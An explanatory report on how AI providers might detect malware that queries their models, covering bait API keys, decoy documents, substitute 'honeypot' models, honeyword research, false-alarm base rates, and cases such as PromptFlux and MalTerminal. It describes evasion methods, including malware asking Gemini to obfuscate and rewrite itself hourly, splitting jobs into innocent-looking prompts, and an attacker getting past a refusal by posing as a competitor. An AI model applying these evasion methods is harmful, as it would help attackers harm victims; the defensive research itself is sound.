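# Using deception and tripwires to detect misuse of AI models by malicious software

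## How malicious software uses AI models, and where a trap can be set

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, for example by stealing passwords, spying on the user, or locking the machine and demanding a ransom. Since 2025, security researchers have been finding malware that uses a commercial AI model for part of this work. While running on the victim's machine, the malware sends a request over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model, and then acts on the answer. The provider may have built the model itself, as OpenAI and Google have, or may only host one that others built. Either way, it answers the attacker's request and has a record of it.

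That record makes a trap conceivable. Defenders of computer networks have long planted false passwords, files and servers that no honest user has reason to use, and watched for anyone using them. Such a device is called a tripwire. A model provider could set tripwires for the programs that send it requests. Malware is only one kind of abusive automated client, meaning any program that uses a model against the provider's rules. Others include resellers' proxies and scrapers that collect a model's answers as training data. Few of the tripwires proposed so far have been tried against real malware.

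### Why malware would ask a model what to do

An ordinary malicious program contains its own instructions. Once an antivirus company has a copy, it can pick out a distinctive stretch of code, called a signature, and block every file that contains it. A program that fetches its commands from a model each time it runs contains less code that can be recognised this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described several such programs, including an unfinished one designed to have Google's model Gemini rewrite the program's source code every hour. Google has since reported others that request code from a model to fetch and run the next stage of an attack.

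Fishbein, in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, points out that malware can also use a model to work out whether it has landed on a personal computer, a server or an industrial controller, and then get commands suited to that machine. If the model picks the next step, the attacker does not need to be at the keyboard. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls this advantage effort displacement.

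The threat from AI-enabled malware is easy to overstate. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, some only by borrowing an AI product's name. Only 12 had appeared on machines that the security firm Palo Alto Networks protects, and about 97% existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal, a public site where people upload suspicious files. Security software that watches what a program does, rather than what its code looks like, caught them as it catches other malware. McBroom writes for Palo Alto Networks, which sells that software, and the count excludes any malware the company missed. Still, the count suggests that malware is very rare among an AI provider's customers, which makes false alarms a serious problem for any tripwire.

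### One request, there and back

A prompt is the text sent to a model. Programs send prompts through an application programming interface, or API, and each request carries an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to bill. Malware makes a runtime model call when it sends such a request while running on a victim's machine.

Malware developers usually write the prompts before the malware reaches anyone, and often put an API key in the program too. The AI provider knows nothing at this stage, but anyone who obtains a copy of the file may be able to read both the prompts and the key. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a toolkit that searches for these traces: prompt templates, providers' web addresses, and the characteristic opening characters of API keys.

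Once on the victim's machine, the program puts together the request, which Akamai says usually contains the key, the model's name, and the messages that make up the conversation. Prompts in malware tend to be blunt because a program has to use the answer without anyone editing it first. Google Threat Intelligence Group recovered one that instructed the model to return only Windows commands for gathering system information. The messages may also contain material from the victim, such as a list of files or the text of a stolen document.

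The request then crosses the victim's network. Encryption hides its contents, so the network's operator, such as the victim's employer, sees little more than a machine contacting an AI company at a certain time. An operator that decrypts its own traffic can see more. Plenty of legitimate software also contacts the same address.

The encryption ends at the provider, which can read the key, the prompt and the choice of model, and knows when the request came and from what network address. It cannot easily tell who the attacker is. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) analyzes a remote-control program found in use on the internet that builds its request to OpenAI on the infected machine and sends it from there, so the address in OpenAI's logs is the victim's. The key may be the victim's as well. According to *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026), if the operator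 supplies no key, the program looks for one in the place where developers commonly store theirs on Windows. If it finds one, the victim pays for the queries, and the provider's records name the victim as the customer who made them. Closing that account would stop the queries but punish the victim instead of the attacker.

An attacker's own API key may also reveal little about who they are. Fishbein describes middlemen who accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and fund an account at a provider for the buyer, and free services that require only a disposable email address. Malware can also use several providers at once. One program, not confirmed in actual attacks, can ask up to four providers to make the same decision, and each would see only its own exchange with the malware.

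The provider can also observe the timing of calls. A program that calls once an hour produces a different pattern from one that calls when a human operator types something. Timing also limits how the provider can respond. The program Raghuprasad examined times out after 60 seconds, so any check that delays the answer longer than that breaks the exchange. That might suit the defender, but it would be easy to notice.

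The provider then sends the model's answer back to the malware, which extracts the useful text and either runs it as commands or passes it to the operator. In one case Google Threat Intelligence Group documented, the malware ran the returned commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server. Security software on the victim's machine may detect those commands running. The provider usually can't tell what happens after it sends the answer, unless something in the answer causes a signal to come back.

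### Where the tripwire can go

The earliest place to set a trap is the client program, the software on the user's side that sends requests to the model. A provider that distributes its own client, such as a coding assistant, can have it attach a hidden marker to each request, then look for requests where the marker is missing or altered. Malware that writes its own requests would send them without the marker, but so would thousands of legitimate applications, so a missing marker is weak evidence by itself. Some malware instead calls AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, and those requests would carry the marker like any others.

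The API key is a more familiar place to set a trap. A honeytoken is a piece of false data that no legitimate user has reason to use, such as a realistic API key left in an old configuration file, which raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, explains that an alert can report the time of the attempt and the network address and software used. Some honeytokens, such as planted web links, raise false alarms when indexing programs follow them. A planted key raises an alert only when someone tries to log in with it. Attackers who know the common brands of honeytoken may recognise them on sight.

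Documents can also carry a tripwire. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations plant files with an invisible identifier embedded in the text. If malware steals such a file and submits it to a model for analysis, a filter at the provider detects the identifier before the text reaches the model. Older decoy documents contacted their owner over the network when someone opened them, which fails here because an AI service typically takes in the text and discards any active content. The newer scheme requires the provider to agree to run the filter.

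A trap can also be set in the choice of which model answers a request. A honeypot is a false system, such as a fake server with a login page, kept to attract attackers and record what they do. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) applies this idea to AI services. Its gateway scores each request and sends suspicious ones to a substitute model, which keeps the conversation going while the system logs it.

The last place to set a trap is the model's reply, which can contain a canary output or a decoy capability. A canary output is a unique marker placed in the reply so that its later use can be traced back to that reply. For example, a provider might include a web address it has given to nobody else, so that any visit to the address would point to one particular request. A decoy capability is an ability that the model seems to offer a suspect client but does not provide, such as a password-stealing script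 that looks complete but steals nothing. Its main effect is to make the attack fail, and unlike a canary output, it may not produce a signal.

### Recording and altering

Some tripwires only record information for the provider and leave the client's answer unchanged, while others alter what the client receives. The same tripwire can do either. For example, the document filter of Raz and colleagues could record that a marked file had arrived and let the request through, or it could block the request.

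When a recording trap flags a customer by mistake, the customer loses some privacy and an analyst spends some time on the case. If the trap alters answers instead, the customer gets a worse product, perhaps without being told, and may act on a false answer. Attackers may also notice the altered answers. Jin tested this in a laboratory with openly available models, measuring how often the honeypot's answers to harmless requests agreed with those of the real model. Agreement fell to 7.6% when the honeypot added a fake credential to every reply. It was 88.9% when the honeypot added bait only when a request looked like an attack, and phrased it in the model's usual manner. A substitute model with no bait, whose sessions the system only logged, reached 92.9%.

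Under the stricter definition used above, that last arrangement is an altering trap, though it alters little. Jin treats it as recording without distortion, which is true of the logging. But the diverted client is talking to a different model, whose answers did not match on about one harmless request in fourteen. Anyone diverted by mistake would get the substitute's answers.

A provider that records requests without intervening learns only what the client sends, while the malware gets its commands and the attack continues.

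### What providers do already

Tripwires compete with more ordinary methods. Providers check accounts and run classifiers, which are models trained to label a request as harmful or harmless. When Google Threat Intelligence Group reports finding an abuser, it says that Google disables the accounts and projects involved and uses what it learned to strengthen the classifiers and Gemini itself. Providers also seem to cancel leaked keys quickly. Fishbein found 647 different keys for AI services in VirusTotal's files and tested them, and about 99.5% no longer worked. Many of the files were old, but Fishbein suspects that providers scan the site and cancel the keys they find. Cancelling a key stops a program that depends on it without any need for deception.

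Classifiers do well on obvious attacks. In one of Jin's laboratory comparisons, Llama Guard 4, a freely available classifier, caught about 92% of the attack prompts, and about 97% of its alarms were correct (its precision). A provider with a tool like that might reasonably ask what a trap would add.

Malware's requests to an AI model need not look like attacks. A system administrator might also ask for commands that list a computer's hardware or copy all the office documents into one folder. Raz and colleagues note that malware can split a job into prompts that each seem innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the same problem with a human attacker, who was refused help, then pretended to be in a hacking competition and got it. The same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Reading the prompts more carefully will not settle such cases. The use of a key that exists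 only as bait is much stronger evidence of misuse, whatever the prompt looks like.

This argument favours some tripwires over others. A fake key or a marked document detects misuse on its own. A decoy model or a weakened answer needs a separate way to decide who should get it. Jin's system uses a classifier for this, so the trap repeats the classifier's mistakes. Because this second kind of tripwire cannot flag fewer innocent people than the classifier behind it, it is only worth using if it does something useful after detection, such as revealing more about the attacker than a refusal would.

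### Models that the provider does not run

A trap at the provider can't detect malware that never sends the provider a request. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, so an attacker can run one on their own hardware or the victim's. Fishbein describes a ransomware prototype, written by researchers at New York University, that queries a model on the infected machine and leaves no trail with any provider. The prototype works only if the victim's computer can run the model. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines whether much smaller models could get around this limit by fitting inside the malware and still being useful after it has broken in.

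Attackers also use other people's computers without permission. Fishbein and a colleague scanned roughly 4,500 computers running eleven kinds of self-hosted AI software and found unprotected computers running each kind. If the model runs on the unprotected server itself, only the server's owner can see the requests. Some servers instead forward requests to commercial providers, which see the traffic as coming from whoever left the server open.

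An analyst who has a copy of the malware can still detect that it uses a local model. The toolkit in *Introducing CAIRN* has a separate search filter for files that contain traces of the software used to run such models.

For now, malware appears to use mostly hosted models. Of the five malware families Fishbein compares, only the university prototype ran its model locally. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers relied mostly on closed models, which are available only through a company's service, according to logs they had accidentally left exposed. Those logs record people working with coding tools, so they are weaker evidence of what malware does when it runs unattended. Fishbein rates the models on hijacked servers as much less capable than the leading commercial ones, and that gap is probably a large part of why attackers still send requests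 where a provider can see them.

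## Decoy passwords, decoy files and honeypots: what earlier research found

Defenders planted decoys on computer networks decades before malware sent requests to AI models. An AI provider that wants to set traps can learn from this earlier work how often innocent people trigger decoys and how easily attackers spot them. Early advocates were optimistic about both. Later measurements, mostly of decoy passwords, gave worse results than they had expected.

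### The claim that nobody honest touches a decoy

In the 1980s Cliff Stoll was trying to catch someone who kept breaking into the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. He planted bogus classified documents on the system and attached alarms to them. The documents also gave a postal address where a reader could supposedly write for more, and a request came in. The intruder turned out to be a German hacker who had been selling secrets to the KGB.

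The word honeytoken came later. In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) forwarded a message by Augusto Paes de Barros to a honeypot mailing list and described the idea as files and other items "that no one should be touching". Spitzner developed the idea in an article that Symantec (2003) published a few months afterwards.

The article's main example is a hospital. Hundreds of employees can open patient records, and rules about who should see which record are complicated and raise many false alarms. So the hospital adds a fake record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. Nobody needs that record to treat a patient, so an employee who opens it is probably snooping. The hospital can detect this without defining normal behaviour.

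Whoever plants a decoy can more or less guarantee that nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, but legitimate users and programs may still touch it. Spitzner conceded that an employee might open a decoy file out of confusion, and recommended using other tools to find out what the person intended. Spitzner also warned, in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, that a marker has to be unusual enough not to appear in ordinary traffic.

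Software also sets off decoys, as when indexing programs follow planted web links. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* advises readers who plant a fake tool server in their AI coding agent's settings to disable the entry first, so that the agent does not connect to it. Security researchers would cause some false alarms too. When Fishbein tested 647 AI keys found in VirusTotal's files, for example, any bait key among them would have triggered one.

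### One real password among twenty

Decoy passwords show most clearly how far a decoy falls short of the ideal, because the ideal can be expressed as a number. A well-run website stores only a hash of each user's password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still guess likely passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. The thief can then log in and look just like the user.

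In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing each user's real password among decoys, called honeywords. They recommended 19 decoys per user. Users never learn that the decoys exist. A thief who cracks the whole file has to choose among 20 candidates for each account.

The website must not store which candidate is real, since whoever stole the file could steal that information as well. Juels and Rivest put it on a separate, heavily protected server, the honeychecker, which stores only the position of each user's real password in the list. When someone tries to log in, the website hashes what they typed and looks for the result among that user's twenty hashes. If there is no match, the site rejects it as an ordinary wrong password. If there is a match, the site sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong. Someone who broke into the honeychecker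 alone would get only the positions, which are no use for logging in.

If all twenty candidate passwords for an account look equally plausible, the thief has a 5% chance of picking the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of getting into two accounts in a row without an alarm is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Less convincing decoys can still be useful. Juels and Rivest point out that even a 25% chance of catching each attempt could be enough to reveal that someone is working through a stolen file.

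After the alarm, the site can alert an administrator and let the login go ahead, move the intruder to a honeypot, lock the account, or make every user choose a new password.

Users can also set off the alarm by mistyping their password. For honeywords that differ from the real password only in their last three digits, Juels and Rivest suggest choosing endings that differ by multiples of 13, so that getting one digit wrong or swapping two neighbouring digits never turns the real password into a honeyword.

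### How thieves pick out the real one

The 5% figure assumes that honeywords look like passwords people would choose, and often they don't. One method Juels and Rivest considered replaces the last few characters of the real password at random. In their example of how this can fail, the list is 57\*flavors, 57\*flavrbn and 57\*flavctz, and the first is obviously the one a person made up.

They also worked out the thief's best strategy, which is to pick the candidate with the largest ratio U(x)/G(x), where U(x) is the probability that a user would choose the password x and G(x) is the probability that the honeyword generator would produce it. If the two probabilities always matched, every ratio would be 1 and the thief could do no better than guess at random. A password like "NewtonSaid:F=ma" has a very large ratio, because a physics student might well choose it but a generator would almost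 never produce it.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, used 104 million real passwords from ten leaked collections to attack the four main methods from the 2013 proposal, with 19 honeywords per account. Their basic attack tried the twenty candidates in order of how common each was in previously leaked passwords. It found the real password on the first guess 29% to 33% of the time, compared with the ideal of 5%. Better statistical models of how people choose passwords raised the success rate to between 34% and 49%. When the attacker also knew personal details such as the victim's name and birthday, the rate was 57% to 68%.

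The average understates the problem, because a thief can start with the easiest accounts. Wang and colleagues simulated a site with about 8.1 million accounts that took drastic action only after 10,000 logins with honeywords. With perfect honeywords, a thief would have got into about 526 accounts before reaching that limit, but the researchers' attack got into at least 615,664. A low limit would let anybody shut the site down by entering honeywords on purpose.

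In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write honeywords (decoy passwords) and tested them with an attack tool from Wang and colleagues. The tool picked the real password about 15% of the time, roughly half the 29% reported for the older methods but still three times the ideal rate. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can close the gap completely, because a few passwords are so much more popular than the rest that no decoy for them could be equally likely.

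Convincing decoys are easier to make for API keys than for most passwords, because providers generate keys at random, whereas people usually choose their own passwords. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, studied passwords made by password managers, which are also random, and found that honeywords for them were convincing only when the site used the same generator as the user. An AI provider can easily meet that condition because it issues the real keys. A bait key generated the same way would be virtually indistinguishable from a real one by appearance, so an attacker would have to recognise it by something else, such as where it was left or how the account behind it behaves.

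### Alarms set off on purpose

Someone who knows a user's real password, such as a malicious customer or somebody who tricked the user into revealing it, can try to guess that user's honeywords. If the honeywords differ from the real password only in the last two digits, 19 of the 99 other endings are honeywords, so a single guess has about a 19% chance of raising a false alarm. Juels and Rivest calculate that using three digits cuts this to about 2%.

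If a site makes every user choose a new password after one false alarm, attackers can easily disrupt it by setting one off. A site that routinely ignores alarms, though, can miss a real theft. Juels and Rivest describe a thief who exploits this by imitating a prankster so that the site doesn't react strongly.

Huang and colleagues measured how often a thief could avoid decoy passwords and how often the decoys could be used to cause false alarms. Their thief knew the victim's passwords from other websites, which is realistic given how many have leaked. Even with the best method they tested, this thief got in without raising an alarm 54% of the time. In around 43% of accounts, one of the candidate passwords exactly matched one the victim used elsewhere, and in those accounts the thief succeeded at least 93% of the time. They also modelled a troublemaker who had stolen nothing but knew one user's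 password and could make 1,000 login attempts. Every method let this person cause a false alarm more than 27% of the time, and the method that was best at fooling thieves let them do it about 89% of the time.

It is hard to catch password thieves with honeywords, or decoy passwords, without risking false alarms. A honeyword that closely resembles the real password is hard for a thief to rule out, but the resemblance also makes it easy to guess for someone trying to set off a false alarm. Adding more honeywords helped a little against thieves but made false alarms more likely. Waiting to raise the alarm until someone had entered several honeywords brought false alarms close to zero for some methods, but thieves then got past more than 81% of the time.

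A random bait key doesn't have this weakness, because nobody will guess it. But someone who finds the key and recognises it as bait could post it on a public forum or put it in a program that thousands of innocent people run. After that, an alarm would be very weak evidence of misuse.

### Decoy documents, and who else opens them

A decoy document has to attract the intruder's attention as well as look real, while a decoy password only has to look real. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues built a system that generates fake receipts, tax forms and similar papers to catch insiders misusing an organisation's files. Their paper, *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, also sets out properties that a good decoy should have.

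A decoy document should be believable. In the test the researchers defined for this, an attacker sees one decoy and one real document and has to say which is real. If the attacker is right only half the time, the decoy is perfect. The decoy should also be enticing, so that the attacker prefers it to other files, and conspicuous, meaning that it takes few steps to find (a file on the desktop takes none). Finally, it should be detectable, meaning that opening or using it reliably raises an alert. The researchers' documents could do this in three ways. A hidden beacon contacted a server when someone opened the file, a watermark let security software recognise the file in memory or on the network, and the text contained fake logins that somebody was monitoring.

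Bowen and colleagues suspected that believability often matters less than a decoy's other properties, because the beacon goes off before an intruder has read the document closely enough to doubt it. An interesting file name may therefore do more than convincing contents. This reasoning does not carry over well to a marker in a model's reply, because reading the reply triggers nothing until the attacker or the malware acts on it.

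The properties that draw intruders to a decoy file also cause false alarms. If the file is easy to find, its owner will keep running into it, and a tempting title may lead a curious colleague to open it. One remedy is to write most of the decoy in a language the business doesn't use and leave a few company names in English. Employees see at once that the file isn't theirs, while a thief has to take it away to translate it, which is much better evidence of bad intent than opening it.

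Decoy files work better because the computer's owner can know which files are decoys and leave them alone. An AI provider can't tell its honest customers where the traps are without also telling the attackers, who are customers too.

Good measurements of false alarms are rarer than demonstrations that decoys attract intruders. Bowen and colleagues tested their decoy documents on honeypots that attackers had broken into. Berdychowski, in *Using decoy documents to detect masquerade attacks*, exposed a server with decoy files to real hackers on the internet and concluded that such files could usefully complement ordinary intrusion detection. But a server put online to attract attackers has no employees doing ordinary work on it, so these tests don't measure how often legitimate users would open decoys by accident.

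### Honeypots, and attackers who expect them

A honeypot has to imitate a whole system, but simple ones, known as low-interaction honeypots, reproduce only the few services an attacker is likely to contact first. In 2018 Alexander Vetterl and Richard Clayton showed that these honeypots can be detected because they usually handle connections with general-purpose software libraries, which respond slightly differently from the server being imitated. A single well-chosen packet was enough to distinguish a honeypot from a real server. Vetterl and Clayton scanned the internet this way and identified 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds.

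The attacker in this case only needs to compare the fake server's responses with how a real server is known to respond, without judging whether its files look real. An attacker can test a decoy model the same way, by sending it questions for which they already know the real model's answers.

More elaborate honeypots run complete systems and are harder to recognise, but they cost more to maintain. Another approach is to combine decoys with software that watches what people do on the machine and on the network. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues proposed this in *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, writing that, in their experience, attackers often easily identify and avoid a detector that works alone.

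Decoys can still work when attackers know about them. The best evidence for this comes from the Tularosa Study, in which Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 professional security testers attack a network. Only some of the testers faced decoy machines, and within each group the researchers told some participants that deception might be in use. They concluded that both the decoys and the warning hindered the attackers. An attacker who has heard about decoys has reason to distrust real machines too, and checking them takes time.

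Bowen and colleagues compare the ideal decoy to encryption. Everyone can know which encryption method was used and still be unable to read the message without the key. Similarly, an attacker could know that a system contains decoys and still be unable to tell which files they are. Bowen and colleagues call achieving this an open problem, and the honeyword results suggest that it is hard. The Tularosa participants were also people, who can become suspicious and slow down, whereas a malicious program with fixed instructions carries on.

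### Why rare false alarms can still swamp the real ones

Suppose that 10 million clients use a provider's models and 100 of them are malware. The numbers are made up, but malware seems to be very rare among a provider's customers. The base rate is the share of clients that are malicious before anyone applies a test, here 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the provider has a tripwire that catches 90 of the 100.

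The tripwire's usefulness depends mostly on its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate clients that it wrongly flags. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms among almost 10 million legitimate clients. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alarms would be real, a precision of less than 1%.

If b is the base rate, d the share of malicious clients caught and f the false-positive rate, precision is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, precision is high only if f is tiny too.

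| Legitimate clients wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 | 90 | 99% |

Catching more malware barely improves precision. If the tripwire in the top row caught all 100 malicious clients, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%.

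Axelsson made this argument about intrusion-detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions that leave traces in ten records each. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because, as computers got faster, harmless records would increase more quickly than intrusions.

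People's reactions to false alarms make this worse. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but cites research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions a long-held view among security specialists that a burglar does best to tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off by accident.

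For the same reason, precision measured in a laboratory does not carry over to real traffic. In Jin's comparison, about 97% of Llama Guard 4's alarms were correct, but that figure depends on the share of test prompts that were attacks. The same classifier would have much lower precision on a provider's traffic, where attacks are far rarer.

It also matters whether a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 million applies to each client or to each request. If it applies to each request, and every client sends 1,000 requests with false alarms occurring at random, about 1,000 innocent clients will set off the alarm at least once. Precision would then be about 8%, compared with 99% if the rate applied to each client.

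*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before responding to a signal, since acting on every one is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. A provider could wait for a second, different tripwire to go off. Suppose there are 100 malware clients and 10 million legitimate ones, and two tripwires each catch 90% of the malware and wrongly flag 0.1% of the legitimate clients. If their errors are independent, requiring both leaves about 81 real alarms and 10 false ones. That is 89% precision, compared with about 0.9% for either tripwire alone. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a security researcher who tests suspicious keys may well submit suspicious documents too.

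A bait key has a better chance than most tripwires of reaching the bottom row of the table. A test for unusual behaviour has to distinguish misuse from all the odd but harmless things that 10 million clients do.

### Predictions for AI providers

If these results carry over to AI providers, six things should follow.

1. Ordinary customers will almost never set off a bait API key. Many of the alarms will still be harmless, because researchers and automated scanners also try keys that they find. A provider that counts every use of a bait key as an attack will exaggerate how much malware it has caught.

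2. A tripwire based on behaviour, such as a missing client marker or strange timing, will flag too many innocent customers to justify closing accounts by itself. It will be useful mainly alongside other evidence.

3. Substitute models and weakened answers will fool malware that has nothing to compare them with. They will fail against a developer who sends the same prompts from a second account that the provider doesn't suspect. That developer is in the position of a thief who already has the victim's password from another site.

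4. Once people know what a marker looks like, some will remove it and others will plant it where it doesn't belong. A filter that blocks marked documents, for instance, could end up blocking harmless text into which somebody had copied the marker.

5. Tempting bait will do little against malware with fixed instructions, because such a program does not browse. A web address planted in a model's reply will work if the malware runs the whole reply as commands and one of those commands visits the address. If the malware extracts a single value and ignores the rest, nothing will happen.

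6. Publishing a trap will not disable it immediately. Copies of the malware that are already on victims' machines will keep walking into it until their developer sends out a new version, unless an AI model is choosing the program's next step and can recognise the trap for itself.

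## Finding malware by the keys and prompts it carries: MalTerminal and PromptFlux

A trap is worth setting only if it reveals something a provider could not learn without one. In 2025, research teams at the security company SentinelOne and at Google searched existing files for API keys, prompts and calls to AI providers, to find malware that uses AI models. Without using deception, both teams found malware that nobody had described before.

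### Seven thousand files with keys in them

In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how their team at SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, searched for the keys and prompts that malware authors often leave in their programs.

Providers' keys have recognisable forms. OpenAI's, for example, contain an identifier written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The team wrote rules describing these forms in YARA, a language malware analysts use to define patterns to look for in files, and ran them over a year of files on VirusTotal. The rules matched more than 7,000 files, which contained more than 6,000 different keys.

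Most of the files were harmless. Cybersecurity News attributes the majority to developers' mistakes, such as sharing a program with a working key still in it. A key in a file is therefore weak evidence of malice by itself, so the team needed a way to narrow down the files.

The researchers focused on files with several keys, since a malware author might include spares in case a provider cancelled one. They also searched for prompts, which are easy to spot in a program file because they are instructions in ordinary language. They then had a language model score how malicious each prompt seemed.

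Researchers used the scores only to decide what to read first, so a wrong score wasted a few minutes. A provider that closed accounts based on the same scores would need them to be far more accurate, because so few of its customers run malware.

*Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) lists the tools the search found. They include programs that look people up, programs that generate attack code, and many imitations of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. They also include an assistant for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and a program for benchmarking penetration testing. The score could identify prompts about attacking computers, but not who had written them or why.

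The team's most notable find was a set of programs it named MalTerminal. The main one is a Windows program that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, which is a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. The set also includes scripts that show the operator a menu, and a crude scanner called FalconShield that uses GPT to check whether a piece of code is malicious.

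MalTerminal sent its requests to an OpenAI endpoint, the web address at which a service accepts requests, that OpenAI had since retired. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* therefore dates the program to before November 2023, which would make it the earliest known malware with a model built into it. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since programmers sometimes copy outdated examples. The endpoint's retirement also means that MalTerminal had probably stopped working long before anyone found it.

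The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed MalTerminal, and raises the possibility that it was a demonstration or a tool for authorised security testing. The scanner doesn't settle whether MalTerminal was meant for real attacks, because a defender might write a scanner to study detection and a criminal might write one to check whether the ransomware would get past it.

### PromptFlux, the program that asked Gemini to rewrite it

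Google's researchers found the malware they called PromptFlux in much the same way. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that they came across it while scanning VirusTotal uploads for code that contacted Gemini. The lead came from a public collection of files, even though Google runs Gemini and receives every request sent to it.

PromptFlux is written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. When a victim opens it, it runs a decoy installer to hide its other activity. It also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google Threat Intelligence Group first identified it in early June 2025. Its filenames, such as one posing as the installer for a screen recorder, suggested that its author was after money.

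PromptFlux used AI through a module called "Thinking Robot". The module sent Gemini a request, using a key written into the program, for VBScript code that would help it avoid antivirus software, and told the model to return only the code. The request named "gemini-1.5-flash-latest" as the model. Because of the "latest" suffix, Google would always supply the current stable release, so the malware would not break when Google withdrew an older one. MalTerminal had no such protection against its endpoint disappearing.

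A later version prompted Gemini to act as an expert in disguising VBScript and to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. Each new version had to keep the decoy installer, the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite. An antivirus signature based on the surrounding code might be useless within the hour, but the key had to survive every rewrite or the process would stop. Gemini could have disguised the key inside the file, where a simple text search might miss it, but the program would still have had to send the real key to Google with its next request.

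PromptFlux was unfinished, and its author had disabled the function that would have replaced the program with its new version. The program did save Gemini's answers to a log file, and it limited how many calls it could make. Google judged that PromptFlux was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network in its current state. Axios reports that the author kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to see whether antivirus products would catch them. Each upload also gave Google's researchers another copy to study.

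Google disabled what it calls the assets associated with the activity, but did not list them. It also used the findings to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini, as it has in other cases. These measures seem to have been enough against PromptFlux.

### What happens when the provider cancels the key

A fixed key works as a signature because the same string appears in every copy of the malware and in every request those copies send. The provider can also cut off every copy's access to the model at once by canceling the key, without first finding the infected machines. But the rest of the program keeps running, so PromptFlux could have kept copying itself to other drives without access to Gemini.

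Copies of the malware may keep sending a cancelled key, and the provider can record where the failed requests come from. If the attacker created the key for the malware and used it for nothing else, the senders are infected machines or researchers running a sample. The key would then work much like a honeytoken, even though the provider didn't plant it.

Attackers can get around key cancellation in several ways, the simplest of which is to include spare keys in the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators of PromptSpy, a malicious Android app, can send it new Gemini keys through their control server while it is running, so they don't have to reinfect the phone when Google cancels a key. The malware then depends on the control server, which defenders can try to block as they would with any other malware.

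PromptSteal (also known as LameHug), which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine, probably reached its model with stolen keys. Cancelling those keys would cut off the malware but, as with NIK C2, would also cut off their rightful owners. Attackers can buy replacements, although prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

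Prompts are easier to change than keys. A malware developer can reword them in each copy, which defeats a search for exact text, or keep them on a server so that the file contains no prompt. PromptSpy takes an intermediate approach: its file contains fixed instructions for operating a phone's screen, and a separate routine adds the goal. Measures like these hinder people who search files, but the model provider still receives the complete prompt with every request.

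Even the complete prompt may look innocent. HonestCue, which Google first saw in September 2025, asks Gemini for a short program that downloads a file from a web address and runs it. Legitimate software often does the same, for instance to update itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that someone who didn't know about the malware would be unlikely to call the prompt malicious. One variant asked only for a program that printed a greeting. HonestCue compiles Gemini's answer and runs it in memory, leaving no copy of that code on the disk for antivirus software to inspect.

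Once somebody has found the malware, the provider can still search its records for a fixed prompt, however harmless the wording, and see which other accounts have sent it. HonestCue's wording would be of little use to an intent classifier, but it would make a decent signature, at least until the malware's author changed it.

### Looking for the connection instead

Defenders who have neither the file nor the provider's records can watch for computers contacting an AI service. Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software, publishes a detection rule that looks for unusual programs connecting to any of a long list of AI companies' addresses. The rule excludes programs that run from the standard Windows program folders.

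Such a rule would probably catch an unfamiliar script that contacts Gemini. It would be less likely to catch QuietVault, a program that steals developers' passwords and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more, because the connection to the provider comes from a tool the victim may use every day.

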